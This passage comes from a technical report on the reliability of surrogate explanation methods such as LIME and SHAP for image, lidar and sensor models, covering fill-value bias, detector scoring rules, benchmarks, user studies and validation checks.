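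The borders no longer cancel if the explainer keeps most superpixels visible. When each superpixel stays on with probability $p$, one with $m$ neighbours gets a coefficient of

$$0.02\,m\,(2p-1)$$

At $p=0.9$, that is 0.096 for a superpixel with six neighbours and 0.032 for one with two, although the model's reaction does not depend on what either superpixel contains.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that black patches strongly affect the predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier. When they blackened parts of a photograph of a flatworm, the network classified it as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they hid. Across many photographs, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as mazes and cartons. After they hid a quarter of the image, most predictions had little to do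 with the original content, and LIME, which chooses the parts to hide by coin flips, hides about half.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different colours filling the hidden patches and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed little better than random lists would. Vision transformers avoid this problem because they process an image as a set of patches, so the explainer can leave out the hidden ones. For convolutional networks, *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares LIME's explanations under black fill, grey fill and a method called layer masking. Retraining a network on partly blackened images also makes it less sensitive to the blackened patches, but the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original.

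Another remedy takes less computation but has a similar drawback. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a brain-scan classifier that changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked areas outside the tumour. They left the classifier unchanged and fitted a linear correction to its outputs, so that its answers for masked scans would match those for complete scans. LIME and SHAP then did better at finding regions that were enough to preserve the prediction. However, the correction is fitted to restore the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour, so it could also reduce a drop in the score that the explanation ought to show.

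### Filling the gap with a plausible picture

Another approach is inpainting, which uses a second model to paint a plausible background over the hidden superpixels. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) introduced this for LIME as LIME-G. *Inpainting Insights* presents a newer version, LILI, and compares the realism of the perturbed images by Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have similar high-level features. LILI scored 6.7, LIME's mean-colour fill 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5, so by this measure the older inpainting method produced less realistic images than filling with a plain colour.

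A good generator can also restore the object that was meant to be removed. In one photograph, the mask missed a few pixels of some rose hips, and the generator used them to paint the rose hips back in. LILI avoids this by extending each mask a few pixels beyond the superpixel.

The study scored each explanation by cropping the image to its top-ranked superpixels and checking how confidently the network still classified the crop. LILI's best average score was −1.82, compared with −1.63 for LIME, where lower is better. But LILI's score came from the best of four mask widths tried on the same 100 images, and scores varied far more between images than between methods. LILI also took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with four for LIME.

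LILI's rankings were slightly less stable between runs, with a Kendall's W of 0.852 compared with 0.889 for LIME. The study suggests that this is partly because the generator's fill for one superpixel depends on which others are hidden. A linear surrogate can't represent that dependence, so the dependence adds to the misfit and therefore to the sampling error.

### Fog, blur and compression

Even with a good fill, a distorted photograph can get a different explanation from a clean one. Fog, camera noise or compression may leave the model's prediction unchanged but move the boundaries of the superpixels. In *Explainers in the Wild*, Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) tried to make explanations steadier by changing how LIME weights its perturbed images. They replaced the distance between masks with two measures of how different images look to people: MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of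 two images at several scales, and NLPD, which measures how visible the differences are.

The experiment used 70 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and versions of them distorted at five strengths. Pairs of clean and distorted images were kept only if the classifier, Inception-V3, gave both images the same top two classes. That left 2,171 pairs, about a third of the possible total. Photographs with mild changes in brightness often passed this test, but only three passed it under the strongest glass blur. Each explanation used 1,000 queries and a kernel width of 0.25.

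To compare explanations with different superpixels, Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez gave every pixel its superpixel's coefficient and added up the squared differences:

| Distance used for the weights | Average difference between explanations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, between masks | 1,181 | 1,012 |
| MS-SSIM, between images | 739 | 745 |
| NLPD, between images | 756 | 704 |

Both perceptual distances reduced the average difference by more than a third, and they beat the cosine distance for every type of distortion. NLPD worked best for local noise and MS-SSIM for blur.

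Some of the reduction may come from smaller coefficients, because the measure depends on their size. If a typical perturbed image is at a perceptual distance of 0.5, its weight at a width of 0.25 would be about 0.018, and a ridge penalty of 1 would shrink the coefficients by about 18%. This shrinkage would cut the squared difference by a third, even if the two explanations agreed no better on which regions mattered. Comparing rankings, or scaling the explanations to the same size first, would rule this out. The study doesn't test whether the steadier explanations are more accurate.

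Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, changed how the perturbed images are made. Ideally, they would have replaced each hidden superpixel with content drawn from the distribution of real images. That distribution is unavailable, so they approximated it by blurring the superpixel, adding noise to it or changing its contrast. They tested this with a vision transformer on 25 reference images, each with three types of distortion at four strengths.

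With the cosine distance, matching the alteration to the distortion, such as blurring the superpixels of a blurred photograph, gave explanations at least as close together as ordinary LIME's. This advantage disappeared with MS-SSIM, although MS-SSIM brought the explanations closer together on average for every alteration used.

Blurring also changes what the coefficients measure. A superpixel blurred over three-by-three pixels keeps nearly all its visible content, so its coefficient measures the model's sensitivity to a slight loss of detail. If the model's output barely changes, all the coefficients are small and any two explanations look similar. A pedestrian could then get a low attribution because a slightly blurred pedestrian is still easy to recognise.

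### Which of a detector's boxes does the surrogate explain?

The models discussed so far return one score per class, which gives the surrogate an obvious number to fit. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, and the list can change length between queries. An engineer therefore needs a rule for turning each list into a single number about the object of interest. *PhaseWin* (2026) notes that a detector's outputs are difficult to handle because they combine category, location, confidence and later processing steps.

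In *Surrogate Object Detection Explainer (SODEx) with YOLOv4 and LIME* (2021), SODEx takes the score of whichever new box of the right class overlaps most with the original box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If no box overlaps by more than 0.4, the result is zero.

The threshold can greatly change an explanation. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian with a score of 0.90. When the explainer hides the legs, the score is still 0.88, but the new box covers only the top 38% of the old one. This overlap of 0.38 is below the threshold, so SODEx returns zero, and hiding the legs appears to lower the score by the full 0.90. With a threshold of 0.3, the drop would be 0.02. The SODEx study found that arms and legs seemed important for detecting people and that heads and faces mattered less often. The threshold may partly explain this, since hiding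 a leg can also shrink the box. The sudden drop to zero is also hard for a linear surrogate to fit, which adds to the sampling error.

Other rules have different side effects. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains the class score of the detector's top detection. If a LIME user picked the top detection again for each perturbed image, hiding one pedestrian might make another the top detection, and the score would hardly fall. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses a similarity score that reflects both location and category. *DExT* (2022) explains decisions about both the box and the class, which could show that a pedestrian's legs determine the height of the box but hardly affect the class.

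A rule for displaying the result can be misleading too. *On Thin Ice* (2025) adapts LIME to images with several detected objects, giving more weight to segments near a box and suppressing distant ones. This makes the map less cluttered, but the map can no longer show whether the detector relied on the background. In SODEx's test, average pixel attribution was higher inside the box than outside it for every detection. Because SODEx has no such weighting, this is better evidence that the detector relied on the people themselves. The test only used images in which a person filled between a third and two thirds of the frame, so the result might differ for small or distant people.

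### Why deleting lidar points is not neutral

Deleting lidar points avoids the problem of choosing a fill value, but the hole still affects the detector. Deleting a car's points doesn't reproduce what the sensor would record if the car were absent or hidden. If the car were absent, the sensor would record points on the road or a wall behind it. If a van blocked the view of the car, the sensor would record points on the van.

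Lidar points also thin out with distance because the beams spread apart. The number of beams that hit a surface falls with the square of the distance, so a car 10 metres away returns about 25 times as many points as the same car at 50 metres. Deleting 20 points might remove a small part of the near car but most of the distant one.

Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022) found in *OccAM's Laser* that a gap in the lidar points can produce a detection. PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, sometimes reported an object in a box that contained no points. They used attribution maps to trace these detections to distinctive cut-outs in the surrounding ground points. An explainer that deletes points at random to remove evidence for an object could create similar cut-outs and add evidence instead.

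### OccAM's Laser, step by step

The method of Schinagl and colleagues estimates how much each lidar point contributes to a detection, using only the detector's outputs:

1. Divide the space into cubes with 20-centimetre sides, called voxels, after shifting and rotating the grid at random.
2. Keep or delete all the points in a voxel together. Distant objects fill fewer voxels, so the probability of keeping a voxel rises with distance. At 25 metres it is 0.15.
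3. Run the detector on the remaining points and compare each new box with the original one. The score is zero if the class differs or the boxes don't overlap. Otherwise it is the new confidence multiplied by the similarity in position, size and orientation. The best-scoring box counts.
4. Repeat this 3,000 times with new random subsets, and give each point the average score of the subsets that contained it.

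The last step amounts to

$$\psi_j=\frac{\sum_i S_i\,\omega_{ij}}{\sum_i\omega_{ij}}$$

where $S_i$ is the score for subset $i$, and $\omega_{ij}$ is 1 if point $j$ was in that subset and 0 if not. If a new box has a confidence of 0.80, similarities of 0.90 in size and orientation, and a centre 0.3 metres from the original, its score is $0.80\times0.70\times0.90\times0.90$, or about 0.45. This makes the score fall gradually as the box moves, without SODEx's sudden drop at an overlap of 0.4.

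The method averages over many partial views and fits no surrogate, so it has no regression to overfit. A regression would also be awkward, because the random grid groups the points into different voxels on every run. The averages still have sampling error. A point 25 metres away appears in only about 450 of the 3,000 subsets. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of that point's average score is about 0.009.

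These averages also have to be read differently from LIME's coefficients, because a point that makes no difference gets the overall average score instead of zero. Subtracting that average leaves $1-p$ times the difference between the average scores with and without the point, where $p$ is the probability of keeping it. At 25 metres, both scores come from scans that have lost about 85% of their voxels at that distance. A point could matter a lot in such a sparse scan but be redundant in the complete one.

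Adjusting the sampling to distance lets one set of runs explain both near and far objects. With a fixed probability of keeping each point, the detector would find nearby objects almost every time and distant ones almost never, and neither result shows which points matter. Choosing the probability still takes some judgement. Schinagl and colleagues doubled it to 0.30 at 25 metres to explain the detections in empty boxes, because these detections were more easily lost.

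Their maps showed that PointPillars relied heavily on licence plates, which reflect the laser strongly. When they retrained it without reflectance values, it relied more on the edges of the car. To check the attributions, they removed the points inside each box in order of rank. Removing the highest-ranked points first worsened detection faster than removing points at random, while removing the lowest-ranked first worsened it more slowly. These results support the rankings, although the test deletes points just as the method does. Explaining one scan took about 50 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

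### LIME on point clouds

Tan and Kotthaus did fit a surrogate to point clouds. They used LIME to explain PointNet, a network that classifies whole objects, on 1,000 test shapes with 1,024 points each. Their supplement shows how the fit changed with the number of clusters, which serve as segments, and the number of queries:

| Clusters | Queries | R-squared | Adjusted R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
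| 1,024 | 1,000 | 0.883 | not meaningful |
| 128 | 1,000 | 0.345 | 0.249 |
| 64 | 100 | 0.389 | −0.728 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.249 | 0.198 |
| 64 | 10,000 | 0.209 | 0.204 |

Tan and Kotthaus conclude that using more clusters greatly improves fidelity, because a small cluster is less likely to mix points with opposite effects. But the regression in the first row has more coefficients than queries, so much of its 0.883 is probably overfitting. They noticed that this explanation looked unlike the others and suspected it needed more queries. The last row is the most trustworthy, and its surrogate accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in PointNet's output.

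Deleting points instead of overwriting their coordinates made little difference to the fit. R-squared was 0.346 with deletion and 0.353 with overwriting, although deletion reduced the average squared error from 0.087 to 0.078. In a separate test, Tan and Kotthaus removed clusters with positive and negative attributions and checked whether PointNet's score moved in opposite directions. On a scale where 1 is best, LIME scored 0.622 and KernelSHAP −0.205 with the top 15% of points removed. They attribute KernelSHAP's low score to the large weights it gives to masks that leave a single cluster, because those masks destroy the object's overall shape.

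The shapes came from computer-aided design models, so their points cover every side of an object. A real lidar records only the surfaces facing it, along with the ground and other objects nearby. The study therefore can't show how a surrogate would handle gaps in the ground points or the loss of points with distance.

### When camera and lidar disagree

Distance also matters when an engineer averages explanations over many objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same street scenes and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 objects. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the camera detector found 8.6%, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%.

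They then trained a third model to predict this outcome from each object's properties, such as distance, category, size and number of lidar points. They used Shapley values to explain the third model's predictions, so the attributions are for these properties, not for pixels or individual lidar points.

An ordinary Shapley value compares each object with the whole dataset, but Cao and colleagues compare each object only with others in the same distance band. Suppose a pedestrian 45 metres away has six lidar points, while the average object has 60 in the whole dataset and eight in the pedestrian's band. If each missing point raises the predicted chance of a lidar failure by 0.005, the point count gets an attribution of 0.27 when compared with the whole dataset and 0.01 when compared with the band. The larger attribution mostly reflects the pedestrian's distance.

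Over all distances together, the most important property was the number of lidar points, followed by distance and category. No single band had that order:

| Distance | Found by camera only | Found by lidar only | Most important property | Its share of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 10.4% | 13.5% | number of lidar points | 0.36 |
| 10–30 m | 11.3% | 22.8% | category | 0.23 |
| 30–50 m | 7.7% | 26.9% | size | 0.34 |
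| Over 50 m | 3.8% | 18.8% | distance | 0.40 |

Some of this change follows from the method. Distance varies by at most 10 metres in the nearest band, which limits its attribution there, while the farthest band has no upper limit. The share for viewing direction likewise fell when Cao and colleagues also separated objects in front of the car from those behind it. Moving the boundaries between bands didn't change the order of the leading properties, but the farthest band always remained open-ended.

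Cao and colleagues also tested the attributions by replacing each method's top three properties with their averages for the band. The model's predictions shifted 5% to 34% more when the banded attributions chose the properties than when the choice came from Shapley values that account for correlated features over the whole dataset. They acknowledge that this test favours their method, because the replacement values come from the same bands. The explained model was particularly weak at predicting which objects only the camera detector would find, so the attributions for those cases are a less reliable guide to why the two detectors disagree.

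## How often do these explanations mislead people about sensor data?

Misleading explanations of real sensor data are hard to count because nobody knows for certain which readings the model relied on. Some researchers therefore build artificial data for which they can work out the right explanation. They can then measure how often explanations are wrong, but studies of users are also needed because a wrong explanation misleads people only if they believe it.

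### A benchmark with known answers

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, tested nine explanation methods, partly on computer-generated birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. To find out how much a part matters to a model, they run the model on the bird with and without that part:

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

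Here $S_j$ is the part and $g_j$ is its true importance. The training data includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is not a strange input for the model.

Tracing a bird's outline and recording the distance from its centre to each point gives a time series of up to 1,251 steps, in which each part of the bird corresponds to a stretch of the series. The classifier wasn't very accurate (its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.63), but the test is still valid because a correct explanation identifies what the model uses, even if the model is wrong.

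Three metrics compare an explanation's attributions $e_j$ with the true importances $g_j$. For the first two, each set adds up to 1.

- Similarity is $\sum_j\min(e_j,g_j)$, the share of importance on which the two agree. If two parts each truly have 0.5 and the explanation gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.7. A perfect match scores 1.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence is essentially $\sum_j g_j\log(g_j/e_j)$. It is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly if an important time step gets almost no attribution. In the same example it is 0.22.
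- AUC is roughly the chance that an important time step gets a larger attribution than a randomly drawn one, so guessing scores 0.5.

These are the averages for the time series:

| Method | Similarity | AUC | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.790 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.907 |
| T-SHAP, windows | 0.424 | 0.490 | 1.055 |
| T-SHAP, regions | 0.386 | 0.490 | 1.784 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 | 5.315 |

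LIME came second on every metric, behind RISE, which averages the model's outputs over random masks without fitting a surrogate. T-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for groups of neighbouring time steps, did no better than guessing on AUC.

LIME's result is more impressive given that it treated every time step as a separate feature and ran 5,000 queries, so chance alone could contribute about 0.25 to the surrogate's R-squared. It also drew each reading independently, which produces jagged series unlike any bird's outline. Even so, an AUC of 0.646 means that a random time step outranked an important one in roughly a third of comparisons. The similarity of 0.442 is harder to interpret, because an explanation that gave every time step the same attribution would score 0.40 if the true importance were spread evenly over 40% of the steps.

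KernelSHAP, also a surrogate method, came last. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it failed because it treated time steps as independent features, but LIME did that too. A default setting may explain the result better. The SHAP package now keeps only ten features by default, and ten of 1,251 time steps would carry about 0.8% of the true importance on average, close to KernelSHAP's similarity of 0.7%. If the benchmark used that default, the score reflects the ten-feature limit more than a flaw in Shapley values.

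On black-and-white images of the birds, LIME had the best AUC (0.932) and divergence (1.217), but the worst similarity (0.293, against 0.380 for the top-scoring methods). Its superpixels separated the bird from the background, but LIME did not divide importance correctly among the bird's parts.

LIME did worst of all on tabular data, with a similarity of 0.560 and a divergence of 3.806. The model's gradient scored 0.980 and 0.092. This test used three features between 0 and 1, and a neural network that learned whether

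$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)>0.6$$

Overfitting to the sample is an unlikely cause, because three features allow only eight masks and LIME ran 1,500 queries. The benchmark's definition of importance probably matters more. It defines a feature's importance as the change in the model's output when the feature falls by 0.01, which is almost the same as the gradient, but LIME set features to zero. If $x_1$ is 1, lowering it by 0.01 reduces the sum by only 0.00006, while setting it to zero reduces the sum by 0.5. The other three methods that compared features with zero also scored poorly, with similarities between 0.60 and 0.64.

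### What applied studies measured

Applied studies use real sensors, but they often lack the measurements needed to tell whether an explanation is right. *Explainable Human Activity Recognition* describes a study of brain signals (EEG) in which strong correlations between channels made LIME's explanations less stable. The study itself, *An Explainable EEG-Based Human Activity Recognition Model Using Machine-Learning Approach and LIME* (Hussain, Jany and colleagues, 2023), does not support this claim. It recorded 75 adults and trained a random forest to distinguish reading, resting, walking and moving a bottle, with 80% accuracy. It shows one LIME explanation for each activity, but reports no repeated runs and no surrogate fit, on held-out inputs or otherwise, and does not discuss correlated channels.

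The claim is still plausible. Many of the features were shares of a channel's total power, such as the share in the gamma band, so one share can rise only if another falls. LIME's tabular software varies each feature separately, which produces shares that no electrode could record. Someone would have to repeat the explanations with different random seeds to find out whether they change.

The review also covers a study by Bijalwan and colleagues, whose model recognised seven activities from motion sensors with about 98.7% accuracy. LIME consistently ranked orientation angles and a feature called "time" above acceleration. The explanations varied between recordings, which the researchers attributed partly to correlated features. The review doesn't report how well the surrogates fit in this study either.

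The energy-system study, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, defines a measure of fit for LIME. One of its models detects power-line faults from six readings, the current and voltage of each of three phases. For each test record, the study computes R-squared on the same perturbed inputs used to fit the LIME surrogate, so this is not a held-out test of the surrogate, even though the record is new to the model. The study describes the fault explanations as very consistent over ten repeats but gives no number for LIME's fit or stability, and the near-perfect scores in its results are for SHAP.

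With six features and 5,000 queries, LIME would overfit its sample very little. Unrealistic inputs are a bigger concern. In a balanced three-phase line, the three currents add up to about zero at any moment, and a fault to ground can move that sum away from zero. LIME varies each current separately, so many altered copies of a normal record could look like faults. A surrogate could fit those copies well without showing how the model distinguishes real faults from normal operation.

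### Blaming a healthy sensor

An explanation can give a healthy sensor a large attribution because the healthy sensor's readings move with those of a faulty one. Suppose an engine's temperature sensor starts to read 20 degrees too high. The controller opens the coolant valve in response, so the reading on a healthy flow meter also rises. The model does not use the flow reading, and it adds 0.01 to its fault score for each extra degree, or 0.20 in total.

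An explainer that fills in missing readings with plausible values can estimate the temperature from the flow. The surrogate then splits the effect equally between the two sensors, as with the two temperature probes, and gives each 0.10. As a result, an engineer might replace the flow meter.

To check whether the model uses the flow, the engineer can set the flow to its normal value and leave the temperature alone. If the score does not change, the model does not depend on the flow for this reading. But this does not show that the temperature sensor is broken, since an engine that really was hot would get the same attribution. To test the sensor, the engineer can compare it with an independent thermometer, or swap in a spare and see whether the high reading disappears.

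In Frye and colleagues' synthetic test with redundant readings, splicing in other records gave wrong explanations in a quarter to two thirds of cases. This is the closest thing to an error rate for this mistake, but the rate for real machines could be quite different.

### Mistaking a useful feature for a physical cause

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only what the model uses, which may not be what causes the event. The "time" feature in Bijalwan and colleagues' study is a possible example. The review doesn't explain what this feature recorded, but if it was the time since the start of a session, and the volunteers always performed the activities in the same order, a model could recognise stair climbing from the elapsed time. LIME would correctly rank time highly, but the model would fail if someone climbed the stairs first.

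The order of activities could also affect a model that has no time feature. Hussain and colleagues had participants rest on a bed, walk, move the bottle, rest on a chair and then read, always in that order. If the contact between the electrodes and the skin slowly changed during the session, a model could use that change to tell reading from walking. Recording the activities in random order would expose the problem. Testing on new people would not be enough if they followed the same order.

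It is easy to trust an explanation too much when it agrees with scientific knowledge. *Comprehensive benchmarking and explainable machine learning analysis of EEG imagery activity recognition* used LIME on a model that detects which hand someone is imagining moving. The explanations highlighted electrodes on the opposite side of the brain from that hand, as physiology predicts, and the paper presents this as evidence that LIME is trustworthy. But several of these electrodes are at the front of the head and also pick up eye movements. If people glanced towards the hand they were imagining, the model might have used the glance. Recording eye movements separately, or asking people to look at a fixed point, would help distinguish the effect of eye movements from that of brain activity.

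Experts may also see causes in explanations that don't test for them. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten experts rated explanations of a model that looks for design shortcuts in software projects. They gave LIME an average of 4.10 for causality and SHAP 3.10, although neither method can establish real-world causes. To test a suspected cause of a fault, an engineer has to change it in the machine itself. If the model's fault score rises with bearing temperature, the engineer could cool the bearing and check whether the fault goes away, not just whether the score falls.

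### Taking a high score as proof

The energy study reports a fidelity of 1.00 for SHAP's explanations of the fault detector and concludes that they are faithful. The fidelity formula compares the model's output with the sum of the attributions plus a baseline. KernelSHAP forces them to match, so the score has to be close to 1 even if the individual attributions are wrong.

In one of the study's examples, a normal record, the voltage on phase C gets an attribution of −0.13 and the voltage on phase A gets +0.05. If the software swapped these two values, the sum would stay the same, and so would the fidelity. If it made the same swap every time, the stability score of 0.998 wouldn't change either. The stability scores in the turbofan study have a similar weakness.

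The study also describes one of its explanations incorrectly. For a record that the model got wrong, the baseline is 0.445 and the six attributions add up to −0.45, so the output is about zero, which means no fault. But the study says these attributions seem to point to a fault. Nothing was wrong with the fidelity score, but it could not prevent this misreading.

LIME's R-squared can be low, so it is more informative than this version of fidelity. However, a high value only shows that the surrogate matches the model on the inputs used to compute it. In the example with two temperature probes, R-squared was 0.86 on fresh perturbed inputs but 0.12 on real readings. An engineer could find this kind of failure by comparing the surrogate with the model on recorded readings from similar conditions. The engineer could catch swapped attributions by replacing one voltage at a time with values from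 similar records and checking which replacement changes the model's output.

### How people use the explanations

Professional model builders often miss problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts whether a person has a high income. Five used SHAP, and six used a model whose workings are directly visible. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, such as replacing the ages of some high earners with 38. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at age 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

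Only three of the 11 noticed that two features contained the same information about education. An engineer looking at the temperature sensor and the flow meter needs to notice that kind of overlap.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This group rated its explanations about as reasonable as the other group rated the real ones. The false charts made them less confident in the model, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. Across both groups, about two thirds rated the model as more ready than not. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant.

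The survey tested how people react to wrong attributions, whatever the cause. It did not test overfitting, because the SHAP package has a special routine for the study's tree-based model that does not need to fit a surrogate. An overfitted explanation may be even harder to spot than the rearranged charts, since it can get the main features right and one or two wrong. Experience helped somewhat, as participants who had used machine learning for longer were less willing to deploy the model.

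Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, tested LIME and SHAP on a model that forecasts a company's monthly sales. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and showed each person ten forecasts:

| Group | Positive answers | Question |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 86 of 200 | Did the explanation help you understand the forecast? |
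| SHAP | 82 of 200 | Did the explanation help you understand the forecast? |
| No explanation | 7 of 200 | Did you understand the forecast? |

The large difference from the group without explanations is encouraging, but the groups answered different questions, and nobody checked whether participants understood correctly. In Saluja and colleagues' example, LIME's most important feature was the time sales staff spent in meetings that month, which lowered the forecast. SHAP's was the number of meetings about top clients a month earlier, which raised it. The two lists of five features had only three in common. Yet the LIME and SHAP groups found their explanations helpful about equally often, which suggests that finding an explanation helpful is a poor guide to whether it is right. In the LIME group, 55% said the explanations were good enough for them to trust the forecasts, compared with 32%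 in the SHAP group.

A better test is to ask people questions that have correct answers. In *INSIGHTS* (2026), 103 people had to identify how time-series models behaved from selected examples. They were right 77% of the time with the paper's method of choosing examples and 68% with an older method, compared with 33% for guessing. The difference between the methods could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Neither method uses surrogates, so the result doesn't show how well people would do with LIME, though the same kind of test could.

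Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared versions of Shapley values in 3,735 interactions with 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. It reports "confidence-inflation" and argues that naivety alone can't explain it, because many participants already knew about machine learning and Shapley values.

### Accidents and wrong repairs

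None of these applied studies or user experiments traces an accident or a wrong repair to a misleading surrogate. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare, because none of the studies followed an engineer from an explanation to a repair. A maintenance log might also record that someone replaced a flow meter without mentioning the LIME chart that prompted it. To estimate how often surrogates mislead engineers, an operator would have to store each explanation with the engineer's decision and the condition of the removed part.

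## What should a perception system check before anyone relies on an explanation?

An engineer has to test several things separately, because an explanation can pass one check and fail another. Burger advises against merging the results into a single score, since the right weighting depends on the application. Burger also doesn't offer a single pass mark that suits every use, so the engineer has to choose the limits, preferably before seeing any results.

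### Before the model runs

The engineer should start by writing down which inputs the explanation has to cover. For the stair climber, this might be "windows from adults with a phone at the waist, where any segment may be replaced by readings from level walking". That choice determines the fill value, the test inputs and the meaning of an attribution. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes keeping a versioned sheet for each explanation method that lists its scope and assumptions. It also recommends stating whether each entry describes the theory or the actual software. This distinction is useful for LIME because its published formula and image software use different distances. Writing down the scope doesn't detect errors, but it is necessary for checking whether a later score comes from the right inputs.

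Next, the software should reject perturbed inputs that no sensor could record. Suppose the fill value is zero in raw units. If a mask switches off all three axes during the same third of a second, the phone appears to be in free fall for long enough to drop half a metre. The window has eight such time slices, and about 66% of coin-flip masks blank out at least one of them. The explainer would have to draw about 2,900 masks to keep 1,000, and those 1,000 would no longer be balanced. Changing the fill value is better than rejecting this many masks.

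The rules should exclude only what is physically impossible. In Burger's census experiment, 99.9% of LIME's perturbed inputs contained a fraction in a column that records whole numbers, such as age. A rule requiring whole numbers would have rejected nearly all of them, although a person can be 40.5 years old. Rules that exclude only the impossible will miss inputs that are possible but very unlikely, such as vertical and forward readings that are out of sync.

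### Testing the surrogate

The engineer can now fit the surrogate and compare it with the model on fresh perturbed inputs, both across the whole neighbourhood and close to the original window. Coin-flip masks rarely keep 20 or more of the 24 segments, so the close inputs need a separate draw, for example with one to four segments overwritten. A low overall score can indicate that the surrogate has fitted chance patterns in its sample, and a low score near the original window can indicate that it works only when about half the window is overwritten. Burger's Target-Model Skill also compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor.

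Both scores can miss a bad fill value if the test inputs use the same one, so some test inputs should contain replacement readings from real recordings. The engineer can also count how often the surrogate outputs a probability below 0 or above 1. In Burger's census experiment, this happened for 18% of held-out records with LIME's own sampler, but for less than 4% when the surrogate was fitted to nearby real records.

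A permutation test shows how well the surrogate would fit by chance. The software keeps the masks and their weights, shuffles the model's outputs among them, and refits the surrogate with the same penalty and feature selection. Repeating this a few hundred times gives the range of R-squared values and coefficients to expect when the outputs are unrelated to the masks. The test needs no new queries, and it accounts for narrow kernels and "top k" lists, which the formula $d/(n-1)$ ignores. With 25 queries and 24 segments, the real and shuffled fits will normally all have an R-squared of 1, so the engineer can see that the score is meaningless.

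The shuffle test can be too strict about weak segments because it treats all the variation in the model's outputs as noise, including the part that the surrogate explains. In the two-stride example, this makes the chance coefficients about 1.7 times as large as in the real fit, so a small but real contribution could look like chance. The test also can't detect unrealistic windows, so a surrogate fitted to 5,000 of them could pass easily.

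Repeating the whole explanation with new random seeds shows which attributions vary between runs, but it doesn't reveal errors that all the runs share, such as a bad fill value. When time is short, the engineer can instead resample the stored queries with replacement and refit the surrogate each time. This estimates the same variation without running the model again, as long as there are many more queries than coefficients.

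### Testing the attributions

A surrogate can match the model's outputs well and still have misleading coefficients, so the engineer should also test the attributions on a case with a known answer. For example, the engineer can add a brief knock to one segment of the forward axis in a recorded window and run the model on both versions. Suppose the knock lowers the probability of walking upstairs from 0.90 to 0.40. The explanation of the altered window should give that segment a large negative attribution, because switching it off removes the knock. Guessing would pick the right segment only about 4% of the time. If the output barely changes, the model isn't sensitive to the knock, so there is no known effect to test the explanation against.

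The injected faults should resemble real ones. Sensors can stick at one value or drift, which affects a whole channel. Switching off one segment leaves most of such a fault in place, as it does with a steady vibration, so an explainer that finds knocks may miss a stuck channel unless it also switches off the entire channel. The test covers only the kinds and sizes of fault that the engineer injected.

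The remaining check is to remove the top-ranked segments and compare the result with removing the same number of random segments of the same length. If the ranking is any good, removing the top-ranked segments should usually change the output more. The engineer should fill the removed segments with a different value from the one the explainer used, since the model's reaction to that value may have produced the ranking. This test catches rankings no better than chance, but it is a weak check on the size of each attribution or the order of the lower-ranked segments.

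Solís-Martín and colleagues use removal for several of their scores. To compute another, acumen, they alter the input according to its explanation, explain the altered input, and use both explanations. A related check suits surrogates that switch segments off by replacing them with a fixed fill value. Switching off a segment that already contains this value changes nothing, so its attribution should be close to zero, and a large one is probably sampling error.

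### One explanation to show and one to withhold

The numbers in this example are calculated from two invented windows. In one, a single stride spans two vertical segments. The classifier returns 0.90 when both segments are present, 0.45 with only the first, 0.30 with only the second and 0.15 with neither. The other window is the earlier two-stride example, where the classifier returns 0.90 if either stride is present and 0.15 if neither is.

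The explainer runs 1,000 coin-flip queries, weights them equally, and fills the removed parts of each input with readings from level walking, so there are no free-fall windows to reject. The engineer has decided to show an explanation only if R-squared on fresh inputs is at least 0.6, both overall and near the original input.

The engineer has also tested this set-up with injected knocks in 40 recorded windows. The classifier's output changed clearly in 30 of them, and the altered segment received the largest attribution in 27 of those 30. The other checks gave these results:

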